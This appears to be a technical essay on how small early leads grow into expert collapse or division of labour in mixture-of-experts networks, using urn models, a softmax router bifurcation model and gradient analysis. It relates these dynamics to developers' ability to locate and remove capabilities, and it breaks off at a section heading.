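# Rich-get-richer dynamics in neural network specialization and their consequences for control

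## Specialization in neural networks and why a small lead can grow

Specialization in a neural network means that one part of the network does more of the processing for some inputs than for others. It often arises unplanned. A part that happens to start out slightly better at some inputs can receive more of the learning signal for them, improve faster than other parts, and then receive more still. This positive feedback is called rich-get-richer dynamics, and it affects how well developers can control a trained network. If a capability, such as knowledge of dangerous pathogens, is in one known part, a developer can study or delete that part, which is harder to do when the capability is spread across the whole network and there is no obvious place to start. But the feedback can also leave one part doing all the processing, or leave copies of a capability in places where no one thought to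 look.

### Parameters, experts and routers

A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. To train the network, developers run examples through it and compute a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Gradient descent shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new examples.

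A parameter that has no influence on the output for an example has a gradient of zero for that example, so it learns nothing from it. Roughly speaking, each part of a network learns from the inputs it helps to process.

A module is any group of neurons or weights that someone treats as one unit for training, measurement or removal. Some networks have built-in modules. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) built layers containing up to thousands of small networks, or experts, and a "gating network" that picks a few of them for each input. Most later work calls the gating network a router and the whole design a mixture of experts.

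Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, describe how a mixture-of-experts layer processes a token, which is a word or a piece of one. The router has one learned vector per expert. It scores how well the token's internal representation matches each vector and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. Only the few experts with the highest scores then process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, each weighted by that expert's share. The skipped experts use almost no computation, which makes the design attractive for large language models, but they also learn nothing from that token.

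### How a small lead grows

When Shazeer and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts layers, the router tended to settle on the same few experts. They called this imbalance "self-reinforcing" because the favoured experts train faster, and the router then selects them even more. *Routing in Gradient Space* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop, in which an expert with more load learns faster, reaches a lower loss, and so receives still more load. That paper also expresses the loop as equations, and *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) does so for the case of two experts.

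*Input Domain Aware MoE* (2025) distinguishes three mechanisms in this feedback loop. The loss steers tokens toward experts that already handle them well. The size of an expert's update grows with the probability that the router assigns to it. And because only the top few experts run for each token, the others get no update from it. This last mechanism can make the imbalance hard to undo, since an expert can't improve on tokens it never receives.

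One expert can gain an initial lead by chance, without being better than the others, because networks start from random weights and see their examples in random order. Li and colleagues show that in an idealized model with two equal experts, an arbitrarily small early advantage is enough for the lead to grow.

Still, whether the leader learns faster depends on the training rule, and it is easy to write a rule under which it doesn't. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) encountered this in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, which presented a procedure for several small networks to divide a task among themselves. A toy case with two units, A and B, shows the difference. There are two kinds of input, each unit outputs one number, and a router initially gives both units equal weight. On the first kind of input, A's output is off by 1.9 and B's by 2.0.

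Under the simpler of the two competitive rules that Jacobs and colleagues compare, the correction to each unit is proportional to its error times its router weight. B, the worse unit, gets the larger correction, 2.0 against 1.9, so it is catching up even as the router shifts toward A. Under the rule they preferred, the correction also depends on how well each unit accounts for the right answer compared with the other. A gets 55 percent of the credit and B gets 45, which makes the corrections 1.04 for A and 0.90 for B, so the leader now learns faster.

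Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, derive that training moves the router's weights toward these shares of credit, which completes the loop. Suppose the router adopts the new split after every round and each unit moves by half its correction. A's share of the first kind of input then runs 55, 61, 68 and 75 percent over four rounds, so a unit that started five percentage points above an even split ends up with three quarters of the learning signal.

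The outcome for the second kind of input depends on which unit is ahead on it. If B is ahead, B comes to handle that kind by the same arithmetic, and each unit specializes in one kind. If A is ahead on both kinds, A comes to handle both.

### Collapse and division of labour

Rich-get-richer dynamics can lead to two outcomes that are very different for a developer. In expert collapse, a few experts do nearly all the work and the rest stop learning. In a division of labour, different parts of the network come to handle different inputs. Shazeer and colleagues reported both. Their router tended to favour a few experts, which they countered with a penalty on uneven use. They add in a footnote that in their experiments the router's choices "naturally diversify as the experts specialize (in a virtuous cycle)".

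The feedback loop alone therefore does not determine the outcome, which also seems to depend on whether an expert's lead stays limited to one kind of input. For that, the router must be able to distinguish the kinds of input, and training on one kind must not also make the leading expert better at all the others. In the model of Li and colleagues, each expert has one overall level of competence and one overall share of the load. Because the model has no separate kinds of input, a division of labour cannot appear in it from any starting point.

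Jacobs and Jordan describe a clear case in which an expert's lead on one task does not spread to another. One of nine objects appears at one of nine locations on a simulated retina, and the network has to report either the object or its location. The router's only input is a signal for which task is on, so it can separate the two tasks from the beginning. The three experts have 36, 18 and zero hidden units (neurons between input and output). A single large expert could have learned both tasks, but in the simulations none did. One of the two larger experts always learned the object task, and the expert without hidden units learned the location task, which is simple enough for it.

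The vowel experiment of Jacobs and colleagues is messier and, for that reason, probably a better guide. They trained mixtures of four or eight very simple experts to tell four vowels apart, using recordings of 50 speakers and testing on 25 more. The vowels form two pairs that are easy to confuse. At the start the router weighted all experts equally, so every expert got errors from all four vowels and they all drifted toward the same compromise. Then one or more of them began to receive slightly more error from one pair than from the other, and their paths split. In the run that the paper follows in detail, one expert of eight ended up separating the first pair, two shared the second pair, and the other five dropped out. That was typical: in every run, all but two or three experts finished with a share of effectively zero. The survivors had divided the labour, and the same process had starved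 everyone else. (As a learning method it worked well. The mixtures needed about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks of similar size.)

Larger networks also show division of labour. In the image classifiers of *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026), which were trained with a penalty for using experts unevenly, most experts were strongly associated with one or two classes of image, while one or two experts contributed across many classes. Hu and colleagues argue that useful specialization can reinforce itself, much as the harmful version of the loop does. Under two extra training losses they propose, slight differences between experts make the routing more decisive, which gives each expert more uniform inputs and widens the differences.

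Training can also end with no dominant expert, when several heavily used experts learn nearly the same thing and the router has to choose among equivalents. Hu and colleagues call this expert overlap. The training signal can encourage this overlap. If training compares only the blended output of all experts with the right answer, each expert learns to cancel the error the others leave. Jacobs and colleagues point out that this couples the experts strongly and tends to use many of them for every case. Their competitive rules avoid this by scoring each expert on its own answer.

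### Counting the parts in use

A simple count of experts says little when some of them are nearly idle. The usual fix is the effective number of parts, the exponential of the entropy of usage:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of use that goes to part $i$. Four parts with 25 percent each give exactly 4, and one part with everything gives 1. If usage is 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, the first part contributes $-0.7 \ln 0.7 \approx 0.25$ to the entropy, and each of the others contributes $-0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.23$. The sum is about 0.94, and its exponential is about 2.6. In terms of usage, this four-part layer is equivalent to one with between two and three equally used parts.

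It makes a great difference whether one takes this number for each input or for all inputs together. *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026) reports both, on a scale from 0 for a single expert to 100 percent for even use. A local score of zero means that every input goes to one expert. A global score of zero means that it is the same expert each time. With units A and B and equally common kinds of input, the possibilities look like this:

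| What happens | Effective number per input | Effective number over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A takes everything (collapse) | 1 | 1 |
| A takes one kind, B the other (division of labour) | 1 | 2 |
| A coin toss sends each input to A or B | 1 | 2 |
| A and B share every input equally | 2 | 2 |

Li and colleagues point out that random routing, like the coin toss in the table, can be perfectly balanced and still carry no information about the task. These numbers can therefore be used to rule out collapse but not to establish specialization, which requires looking at which inputs go where.

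Using more effective experts per input doesn't necessarily make a model better. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares two designs for recognizing emotions, one averaging 1.88 effective experts per input and the other 3.25, and finds no significant difference in accuracy.

Usage also doesn't show whether the network needs a part for anything. Researchers test that by ablation, which means switching a part off, usually by setting it to zero, and measuring what changes. A good ablation needs a comparison, because deleting enough of any network will break it. *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026) includes one. In three base language models, zeroing a small set of parameters identified as supporting coding reduced the score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, to exactly zero. The models did not collapse in general, and zeroing an equal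 number of other parameters of matched size did not remove the ability to write code, so the loss was fairly specific to coding.

### Four tests of control

Control here means a developer's ability to find, inspect, remove, or switch on or off a capability inside a network. A developer who hopes to get this control from specialization would want to be able to find the part that has the capability, see what else that part does, and remove it without damaging the rest of the network or leaving a copy of the capability elsewhere.

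The part of a network that handles a task is easiest to find when the architecture already divides the network into candidates. In a mixture of experts, the router's choices suggest where to look. In an ordinary network, researchers have to search, and Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) suspect in *Gradient Routing* that locating the exact sub-network for a task after training is very hard. They instead choose the location before training, by letting selected data update only selected parameters.

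To interpret an expert, a developer needs to know what it does as well as where it is. If an image expert handles only one or two classes, a developer can describe it briefly and guess what the model would lose without it. Experts that contribute to many classes have no such short description. Interpretation is also harder when nearly identical inputs go to different experts, a failure that Hu and colleagues call routing ambiguity, because there is then no stable description of what each expert does.

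Networks differ in how cleanly part of their knowledge can be removed. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) confined knowledge of a topic to dedicated parameters during training and then zeroed those parameters, which left the model's other knowledge "mostly intact". Removal works badly in a collapsed network because one expert does all the work. That expert is easy to find, but removing it also removes everything else the network can do.

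Showing that no copy of the knowledge remains elsewhere in the network is the hardest part, because a successful ablation can look like proof. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moved hazardous biology knowledge in existing models into experts meant for deletion. After those experts were deleted, the remaining parameters still retained 30.5 to 36.6 points on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of such knowledge, and removing those points took a separate cleanup step.

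Even a low test score can mislead, since the knowledge may be present but suppressed. One check is to retrain the model on the topic and see how quickly the knowledge comes back, which Shilov and colleagues did with biology. They compared their own model with one treated with RMU, a method that only scrambles the model's internal representations of a topic after training. The RMU model returned to the baseline after 13 million tokens of retraining, while theirs needed 92 million. A model that had never trained on the articles labelled as biology needed 85 million, so by that measure their removal worked about as well as leaving those articles out of training.

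Rich-get-richer dynamics complicate this last test. In the vowel experiment, all the experts first moved toward a compromise solution for all four vowels, and most lost their share only later. An expert whose share falls to zero stops changing, so it keeps what it has already learned. Jacobs and colleagues do not report whether the idle experts could still sort vowels, but an expert with no measured usage may well retain a rough version of the skill that a more heavily used expert now performs.

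## A mathematical model of when one expert takes over

The feedback in a real router is hard to analyse directly because the router, the experts and the data all influence one another. Mathematicians have studied the same kind of feedback for about a century in a much simpler process called the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another ball of the same colour, so each red draw makes red more likely on the next draw.

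### Relative and absolute leads

*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) describes how the share of red balls in a Pólya urn settles at a random value, with every share between 0 and 100 percent equally likely. One run may settle at 23 percent red and the next at 71, but neither colour eventually takes over.

An early lead therefore lasts in this urn without turning into a monopoly. Suppose the urn holds 60 red and 40 black balls. On average, the next 100 draws add 60 red and 40 black, so red's lead grows from 20 balls to 40 but the ratio stays at three to two.

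The result changes if the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. When red leads 60 to 40, its chance is then 3,600 out of 5,200, or 69 percent. That is more than its 60 percent share, so the share tends to rise, which raises the chance further. If the chance is proportional to the square root instead, red's chance is 55 percent and its share tends to fall.

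| A colour's chance is proportional to | Red's chance at 60 red, 40 black | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| the square root of its number of balls | 55% | equal shares |
| its number of balls | 60% | lasting but random shares |
| the square of its number of balls | 69% | one colour gets every draw after some point |

Red's absolute lead tends to grow in all three cases, so a growing absolute lead is no sign of a takeover. What matters is whether the relative lead grows, that is, whether the leader's share of new draws exceeds its share so far. (Pemantle's survey applies the same distinction to competing technologies and to nerve cells that compete to grow.)

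Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, review the exact condition for a monopoly. Let $F(k)$ be the weight of a colour with $k$ balls, so that its chance of the next draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If every colour follows the same rule, one colour gets all but finitely many draws exactly when

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{F(k)} < \infty .$$

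In the proof, each colour gains balls independently, and a colour with $k$ balls waits a random time averaging $1/F(k)$ for its next one. If these average waits have a finite sum, the colour collects infinitely many balls in finite time. Once the first colour does so, the others gain no more balls. For weights of the form $k^\beta$, the sum is finite only if $\beta$ is above 1.

Gottfried and Grosskinsky also let the colours differ in fitness, a constant that multiplies each colour's weight. Under proportional feedback, the fittest colour ends up with nearly all the draws, regardless of the early draws. When feedback is strong enough for the sum above to be finite, a less fit colour can gain a monopoly by luck. If a router's feedback is this strong, a developer who finds one expert handling all the inputs can't conclude that it was the best one to begin with.

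Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, studied two competitors under faster-than-proportional feedback and found that a clear leader may take a long time to emerge but then very rarely loses its position. For example, if there are many balls and one competitor has 52 percent of them, its share will almost certainly never drop back to 51 percent.

### Two experts with scores

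O. M. Kiselev of Innopolis University applies similar reasoning in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* to a router that chooses between two experts. Each expert $i$ has a score $r_i$, and the router picks an expert at random with probabilities given by the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/T}}{e^{r_1/T} + e^{r_2/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the choice depends on the scores. At a low temperature, a small difference in score is enough for the router to pick the same expert nearly every time. After each choice, both scores change by a small step of size $\eta$:

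$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + \eta\,\big(a \cdot [i \text{ chosen}] - \gamma r_i + b_i\big)$$

The bracket $[i \text{ chosen}]$ is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the other, so only the chosen expert gets the increment $a$. The term $\gamma r_i$ makes every score decay toward zero unless new increments replenish it. The last term, $b_i$, is a constant push from outside, for example from data that suit one expert better.

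If the steps are small, the randomness averages out over many choices, and expert $i$ receives the increment a fraction $p_i$ of the time. The scores then follow

$$\frac{dr_i}{dt} = a\,p_i - \gamma r_i + b_i .$$

Only the difference between the scores affects the choice. Write $y = r_1 - r_2$ for that difference and $h = b_1 - b_2$ for the outside bias toward the first expert. For two experts, the softmax formula gives $p_1 - p_2 = \tanh(y/2T)$, where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from $-1$ to 1 and is nearly equal to its argument close to zero. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

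$$\frac{dy}{dt} = a \tanh\frac{y}{2T} - \gamma y + h .$$

The first term is reinforcement, which widens a lead, and the second is decay, which narrows it.

Without decay, this router is an extreme kind of Pólya urn. Each expert's score would be the number of times the router had chosen it, and its chance of being chosen again would grow exponentially with that number. In an example from Gottfried and Grosskinsky, three competitors start with 6, 4 and 4 balls, and a competitor with $k$ balls has weight $e^k$. The chance that the leader wins every draw from then on is between 65 and 71 percent. The experts in Kiselev's model can therefore share the work stably only because old choices fade.

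### The threshold

Suppose there is no outside bias and the scores are nearly equal. Since tanh is then close to its argument, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dy}{dt} \approx \Big(\frac{a}{2T} - \gamma\Big)\, y .$$

If $a$ is below $2\gamma T$, the bracket is negative and any small lead shrinks until the experts are level again. Above that threshold, the bracket is positive and any small lead grows. Kiselev proves that balance is the only resting state below the threshold, and that there are exactly two stable states above it, each with a different expert in the lead.

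The growth stops short of a complete monopoly because reinforcement has a ceiling. However far ahead the leader is, the reinforcement term can't exceed $a$, while decay keeps increasing with $y$. With $\gamma = T = 1$ the threshold is 2, and for $a = 3$ the terms work out as follows:

| Score difference $y$ | Leader's share of choices | Reinforcement | Decay | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.15 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
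| 1 | 73% | 1.39 | 1.00 | +0.39 |
| 2 | 88% | 2.28 | 2.00 | +0.28 |
| 2.58 | 93% | 2.58 | 2.58 | 0 |
| 3 | 95% | 2.72 | 3.00 | −0.28 |

A router that initially gives one expert 52 percent of the load ends up giving it about 93 percent and the other expert about 7 percent. With $a = 1.5$, the same initial lead of 0.1 would disappear because reinforcement would be only 0.07, while decay would be 0.10.

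Kiselev also simulated the original step-by-step rule with batches of tokens. Lasting imbalance appeared roughly where the formula predicts, though at somewhat lower temperatures, because a lead grows very slowly near the threshold and the runs had limited time. Since the equation is derived from the same rule, the simulations confirm that the averaging step is sound but don't test whether real routers follow the rule.

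With $N$ experts, the balanced state becomes unstable at $a = N\gamma T$. At balance each expert has a share of $1/N$, and a small rise in its score increases that share in proportion to its current size, so adding experts weakens the feedback on each one. With eight experts and $\gamma = T = 1$, the threshold is $a = 8$.

This result covers only small disturbances, and Kiselev warns that it does not replace a full analysis of many experts. For example, solving the same equations for eight experts with $a = 7$, just under the threshold, gives another stable state in which one expert takes more than 99 percent of the choices. A balanced router with many experts may therefore recover from any small lead but not from a large one.

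### Dislodging a leader

If a developer applies a constant bias against the leader in the earlier example of two experts at 93 and 7 percent, the bias can dislodge the leader only if it exceeds the net change in the leader's favour at every point on the way down. That net change is zero at the 93 percent share ($y = 2.58$), rises as the leader's share falls, and peaks at about 0.415 when the share reaches 79 percent.

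A bias of 0.40 therefore lowers the leader's share only to 82 percent. A bias of 0.42 exceeds the peak, so the other expert takes the lead and ends up with 96 percent.

Removing the bias afterwards does not restore the old leader. The new leader settles at 93 percent, and reversing that would take a bias of more than 0.415 in the opposite direction. Between the two limits, either expert can lead under the same settings, and only the history of the run determines which one does. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

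For any $a$ above the threshold, Kiselev derives the bias needed to dislodge the leader:

$$H(a) = 2\gamma T\,(\sinh q \cosh q - q), \qquad \cosh q = \sqrt{\frac{a}{2\gamma T}}$$

With $\gamma = T = 1$, this gives 0.415 for $a = 3$ and 1.07 for $a = 4$, so raising the reinforcement by a third makes the leader more than two and a half times as hard to dislodge.

While the leader is still at 52 percent, a bias just above 0.05 is enough to reverse its lead. This is about an eighth of the bias needed later. But if Oliveira's result carries over, there may be no clear leader to act against early on.

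In either case, bias only determines which expert leads. Above the threshold, balance is unstable, so a developer who wants both experts in use has to weaken the feedback itself. This can be done by lowering $a$, raising $\gamma$ or $T$, or penalizing heavy use, as load-balancing methods do.

Delay also slows recovery in routers trained by gradient descent. In *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) analyse how a neglected expert recovers after becoming the better of two. If its advantage stays constant, its recovery time is roughly inversely proportional to its starting probability, so an expert at 0.1 percent takes about ten times as long to recover as one at 1 percent.

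Xu and colleagues disagree with Kiselev about whether extreme concentration lasts. In their simplified model it is temporary, because an expert that can keep learning never permanently loses its probability. But that probability can still settle at a very low level, and a long temporary imbalance may outlast the training run.

Routers in real language models do settle early. In *OLMoE* (2024), a model in which the router picks 8 of 64 experts for each token, up to about 60 percent of the choices after the first 1 percent of pretraining matched those of the finished model. Random choices would match 12.5 percent of the time. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) reports a similar sharp rise in agreement within the first few thousand training steps. These results would be expected if early leads become locked in, but also if the router found a good way to divide the inputs early on and later training did not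 favor changing it.

### Two kinds of input

In Kiselev's equation, as in the model of Li and colleagues, all inputs are interchangeable, so a division of labour cannot appear. A simple extension, which is only an illustration and is not in Kiselev's paper, has two kinds of input, code and prose. The router keeps a separate pair of scores for each kind, and inputs of one kind do not affect the scores for the other.

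Each score difference then independently follows the equation above. Above the threshold, code ends up mostly with one expert, and prose ends up mostly with the same expert or the other one. If nothing favours either expert, there are four equally likely outcomes. In two of them, one expert handles mostly code and the other mostly prose. In the other two, a single expert takes 93 percent of both code and prose.

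In this model, an expert's lead on one kind of input gives it no advantage on the other, yet the two experts divide the work only half the time. Such a division is less likely with more experts and more kinds of input. If each of eight kinds of input went to one of eight experts at random, the chance that every expert got exactly one kind would be about 0.24 percent.

Feedback can make an assignment permanent, but something else has to make a divided assignment more likely than a lopsided one. Limited capacity might do this. If learning code makes an expert worse at prose, the other expert gains an advantage on prose.

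Kang and Oh had analysed a case of this sort by 1996 in *Statistical Mechanics of the Mixture of Experts*, which Kiselev names as the closest predecessor. Their network has two simple experts and a router, and the whole network learns from examples produced by a "teacher" network of the same design. The teacher uses one rule in one half of the input space and a different rule in the other. Neither of the learner's experts can represent both rules, so the best solution is to divide the space as the teacher does.

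The learner finds that division only if it has enough data. With too few examples, the router's split is little better than random, so both experts receive inputs from both halves. Each fits a compromise between the two rules, and neither specializes. At a critical number of examples, the symmetry breaks and each expert starts to match one of the teacher's experts. In the case that Kang and Oh plot, this happens at 51.5 examples per input dimension. With four experts under a two-level router, there are two such transitions. The experts first separate into two pairs, and the members of each pair separate only with more examples.

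In Kang and Oh's model, broken symmetry is the desired result, whereas in Kiselev's it means that one expert has taken over. Kang and Oh also use a different method, approximating where a noisy learning process ends up after a long time instead of following a small lead as it grows.

### Small trained networks

Kiselev also trained three small models in which the experts learn. In the simplest, two experts that can each produce only a straight line are trained to fit a curve made of two nearly straight pieces with a jump between them. The router blends their outputs smoothly based on the input. With little or no outside bias, the model used both experts and placed the boundary between them close to the jump. Under a strong bias, the router sent everything to one expert and the error rose.

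The next model has the same task but uses hard top-1 routing, in which only the expert with the highest score runs. This choice has no useful gradient, so Kiselev used a common workaround in which the router learns as though the network had blended both experts by their softmax probabilities. As the bias grew, one expert's share of the load quickly rose to nearly 100 percent. A penalty on uneven use delayed this and made the transition more gradual. In a separate test at a fixed bias, weak penalties had almost no effect, and the load evened out substantially only above a certain penalty strength.

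In the smooth model, the losing expert still gets 7 percent of the choices and a small increment each time, so a sufficient bias can always bring it back. Under hard top-1 routing, an expert whose score is lower for every input is never chosen and gets no increment. Kiselev calls the resulting states "dead-router" regimes and describes them as practically irreversible. The formula for the dislodging bias doesn't apply to them, and it probably makes recovery look easier than it is in sparse models.

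The last experiment uses small images of handwritten digits and two hard-routed experts, with results averaged over five random starts. Without a balancing penalty, stronger bias led to more uneven loads and lower accuracy. With the penalty, the loads stayed closer to even and accuracy did not fall in the same way.

In all three experiments, the outside bias is the main thing pushing the router toward one expert. The experiments show that a bias can cause a collapse and that a penalty can counteract it. They are much weaker evidence for the equation's central claim that a small chance lead grows into a takeover by itself.

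### Scores, skill and usefulness

The equation also leaves out learning by the experts. An expert's score rises by $a$ whenever the router picks it, whether it handled the input well or badly. In a trained network, this feedback occurs only if use improves the expert and the improvement makes the router prefer it. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) points out that when two experts are identical, the output is the same whichever one the router prefers. The router can't begin to learn a preference until random differences arise between the experts. The feedback strength $a$ therefore stands for a chain of effects, each of which can change during training. Kiselev does not estimate $a$ or $\gamma$ for any large model, so the threshold explains how a takeover could happen but can't yet predict when one will.

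The model also describes only load, which is different from usefulness. The experts in the digits experiment were deliberately narrow, with only four units in the middle. Kiselev notes that if the experts are wide enough, one can solve the task alone, and a collapse hardly affects accuracy. An expert with half the load may then contribute almost nothing that the other couldn't.

Evening out the load doesn't necessarily make the experts more distinct, either. On mixtures of text-classification tasks, Li and colleagues measured how much of each expert's learning signal came from its main task. Load-balancing losses made the loads more even but left that proportion about the same.

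## How expert collapse happens in mixture-of-experts models

In a trained network, the effects in the chain behind Kiselev's feedback strength are gradients, which one can calculate for a single token.

### One training step

The notation here follows Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*. A token reaches the layer as a vector $x$, its hidden state. Expert $i$'s score is $z_i = r_i \cdot x$, where $r_i$ is the router's vector for that expert, called its router row. A softmax over the $k$ highest scores gives the weights $p_i$, and the layer outputs

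$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} p_i\, E_i(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$.

Suppose there are four experts with scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and $k$ is 2. Experts 1 and 2 run, with weights 0.73 and 0.27. On the way back, each expert's error signal is multiplied by its weight, so expert 1 gets about 2.7 times as strong a signal as expert 2, other things being equal. The router learns from the same error. If $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss would change if expert $i$'s output counted for more, the gradient on each chosen score is

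$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i\Big(g_i - \sum_j p_j g_j\Big).$$

With $g_1 = -1$ (more of expert 1 would help) and $g_2 = 0.5$ (more of expert 2 would hurt), the gradients are −0.29 and +0.29, so gradient descent raises expert 1's score and lowers expert 2's by the same amount.

Experts 3 and 4 did not run. Small changes to them or to their router rows would not alter $y$, so all their gradients are zero. Expert 3 might be the best of the four at this token, but nothing in this training step could show it.

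Expert 3 can still get the token if expert 2's score falls below its own. If the scores move by the full gradient and $g_1$ and $g_2$ stay the same, expert 2's score falls from 1.0 to 0.71 and then to 0.49, just below expert 3's. Updates from other tokens can also move expert 3's router row. Both are unlikely for an expert that few tokens reach.

Whether the router rows of unchosen experts get a gradient depends on whether the softmax comes before or after expert selection. In the layer that Hu and colleagues describe, the router applies the softmax to all the experts' scores before selecting any, so these rows do get a gradient, though the unchosen experts themselves get none. This gradient does not necessarily make the unchosen experts more likely to be selected. If more of the chosen experts' output would lower the loss, it pushes the unchosen experts' scores further down.

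In the 1991 mixtures of Jacobs and colleagues, every expert ran on every input, so a neglected expert still received a small learning signal. Shazeer and colleagues used sparse layers, in which an expert that wasn't selected for an input received no signal from it. To compensate, they added random noise to the scores before selection, so that an expert that would have narrowly missed selection occasionally received a token. They also initialized the router's weights to zero, so that noise alone determined the first choices.

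Neither measure was enough to keep the load balanced. In a layer with 256 experts, four of them active per token, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load when there was no balancing penalty, which means it handled about 28 percent of all tokens. Overall, the load was as uneven as if about 25 experts shared the work equally and the other 231 did nothing. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, was 39.8, compared with 35.6 or 35.7 with a penalty. A separate model trained with the penalties reached 39.7 with only 32 experts, so the collapsed model predicted text about as well as a model with an eighth as many experts.

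### How a lead spreads from one token to others

Ahrac and colleagues noticed that the gradients of a router row and of its expert point the same way. For a token that the router sends to expert $i$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = \gamma_i\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{i,k}} = \delta_{i,k}\, x,$$

where $w_{i,k}$ holds the input weights of one neuron in the expert, and $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_{i,k}$ are single numbers. Both gradients are multiples of $x$. Over training, the router row and the expert's input weights therefore both accumulate weighted sums of the same tokens, namely those that the router sent to that expert. Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling.

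An expert's lead on one kind of input can spread to others, depending on how similar their hidden states are. If training adds $c\,x$ to an expert's router row, where $x$ is a token's hidden state, the row's score for another token with hidden state $x'$ changes by $c\,(x \cdot x')$. For vectors of equal length, this change is the gain on the first token multiplied by the cosine similarity of the two vectors, so a tenth of the gain carries over at a similarity of 0.1 and nine tenths at 0.9. An expert can therefore get ahead on code alone when code and prose have very different hidden states, but when all hidden states look alike, a lead on one token extends to almost all the others.

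Expert usage can be uneven even before training starts. In *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that routers with random weights spread tokens across the experts when hidden states are diverse, but send them to the same few experts when hidden states are nearly identical. The initial imbalance may therefore depend on the architecture as well as on chance.

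The evidence for coupling in trained models is decent but uneven. Ahrac and colleagues gave OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B the titles of 1,000 Wikipedia articles. In all three, experts with higher router scores for a token also tended to respond to it more strongly, measured before the expert's nonlinearity. The difference between chosen and unchosen experts was clear only in OLMoE. In DeepSeek, one of the two measures of response was higher for chosen experts in just 22 of 40 layers. In a billion-parameter model that Ahrac and colleagues trained themselves, the correlation rose early in training and then partly declined, but stayed above the level for randomly matched routers and experts.

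They also removed the direction of the router row from the input of the chosen experts, one OLMoE layer at a time, without changing which experts ran. In 15 of 16 layers, this hurt predictions 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction. The experts therefore use information in the router's direction, but that direction isn't uniquely important. Only one layer was hurt more by removing it than by removing any of the 32 control directions.

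The unevenness may come partly from the optimizer. AdamW, which most large models use, rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so the two updates no longer have to point in the same direction.

Load-balancing penalties disturb the coupling more directly. The usual penalty depends on a softmax over all experts, so every token sends a gradient to every router row, including the rows of unchosen experts. Ahrac and colleagues trained a pair of billion-parameter models from the same starting weights on about 50 billion tokens, with 64 routed experts per layer and six active per token. One model used the penalty, and the other adjusted a bias on each expert's score, which balances the load without sending gradients to the router. In the three layers they measured, the average similarity between router rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with the penalty and 0.13 to 0.32 with the bias.

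The more alike the rows are, the less the router can distinguish between experts. But the first model also had a router z-loss, which penalizes large router scores, so the difference may not be due entirely to the load penalty.

In *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, Lv, Ma and colleagues start from the opposite premise, that ordinary training does too little to match routers to experts. They add a loss that treats each router row as a stand-in for the tokens routed to its expert and trains the expert to respond strongly to that row. The two views are compatible if coupling arises by itself but remains loose, which is roughly what the measurements on DeepSeek suggest.

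### A router made of running averages

If a router row is mostly a summary of the tokens its expert has received, a plain average of those tokens should work in its place. Ahrac and colleagues tested this with a router based on K-means, a standard clustering method. Each expert keeps a running average of the hidden states it has processed, and each token goes to the experts whose averages are most similar to it. The router has no learned weights, but it uses the same balancing bias as before.

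MaxVio measures load imbalance as the amount by which the busiest expert's load exceeds the average, divided by the average. A value of 0.5 means the busiest expert gets 50 percent more tokens than average.

| Router | MaxVio | Training perplexity | Perplexity on C4 (web text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, with load penalty | 0.526 | 15.09 | 20.54 |
| Learned, with bias | 0.084 | 15.01 | 20.40 |
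| K-means, with bias | 0.037 | 15.40 | 21.01 |

The K-means router gave the most even load, but its training perplexity was 2.6 percent higher than that of the best learned router. As one would expect from a method based on averages, the gap was largest on rare tokens, absent on the most common ones, and larger for tokens near the boundary between experts.

The experiment by Ahrac and colleagues shows that running averages are good enough to route by in one model of one size. They go a little further and conclude that tracking averages is a substantial part of what learned routers do. But experts adapt to whatever tokens they get, so a quite different way of dividing the tokens might have given a similar perplexity. The result fits with the early settling of routers in OLMoE and FLAME-MoE, since a router row that accumulates an expert's past tokens will tend to attract more tokens like them.

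### Whether neglected experts recover

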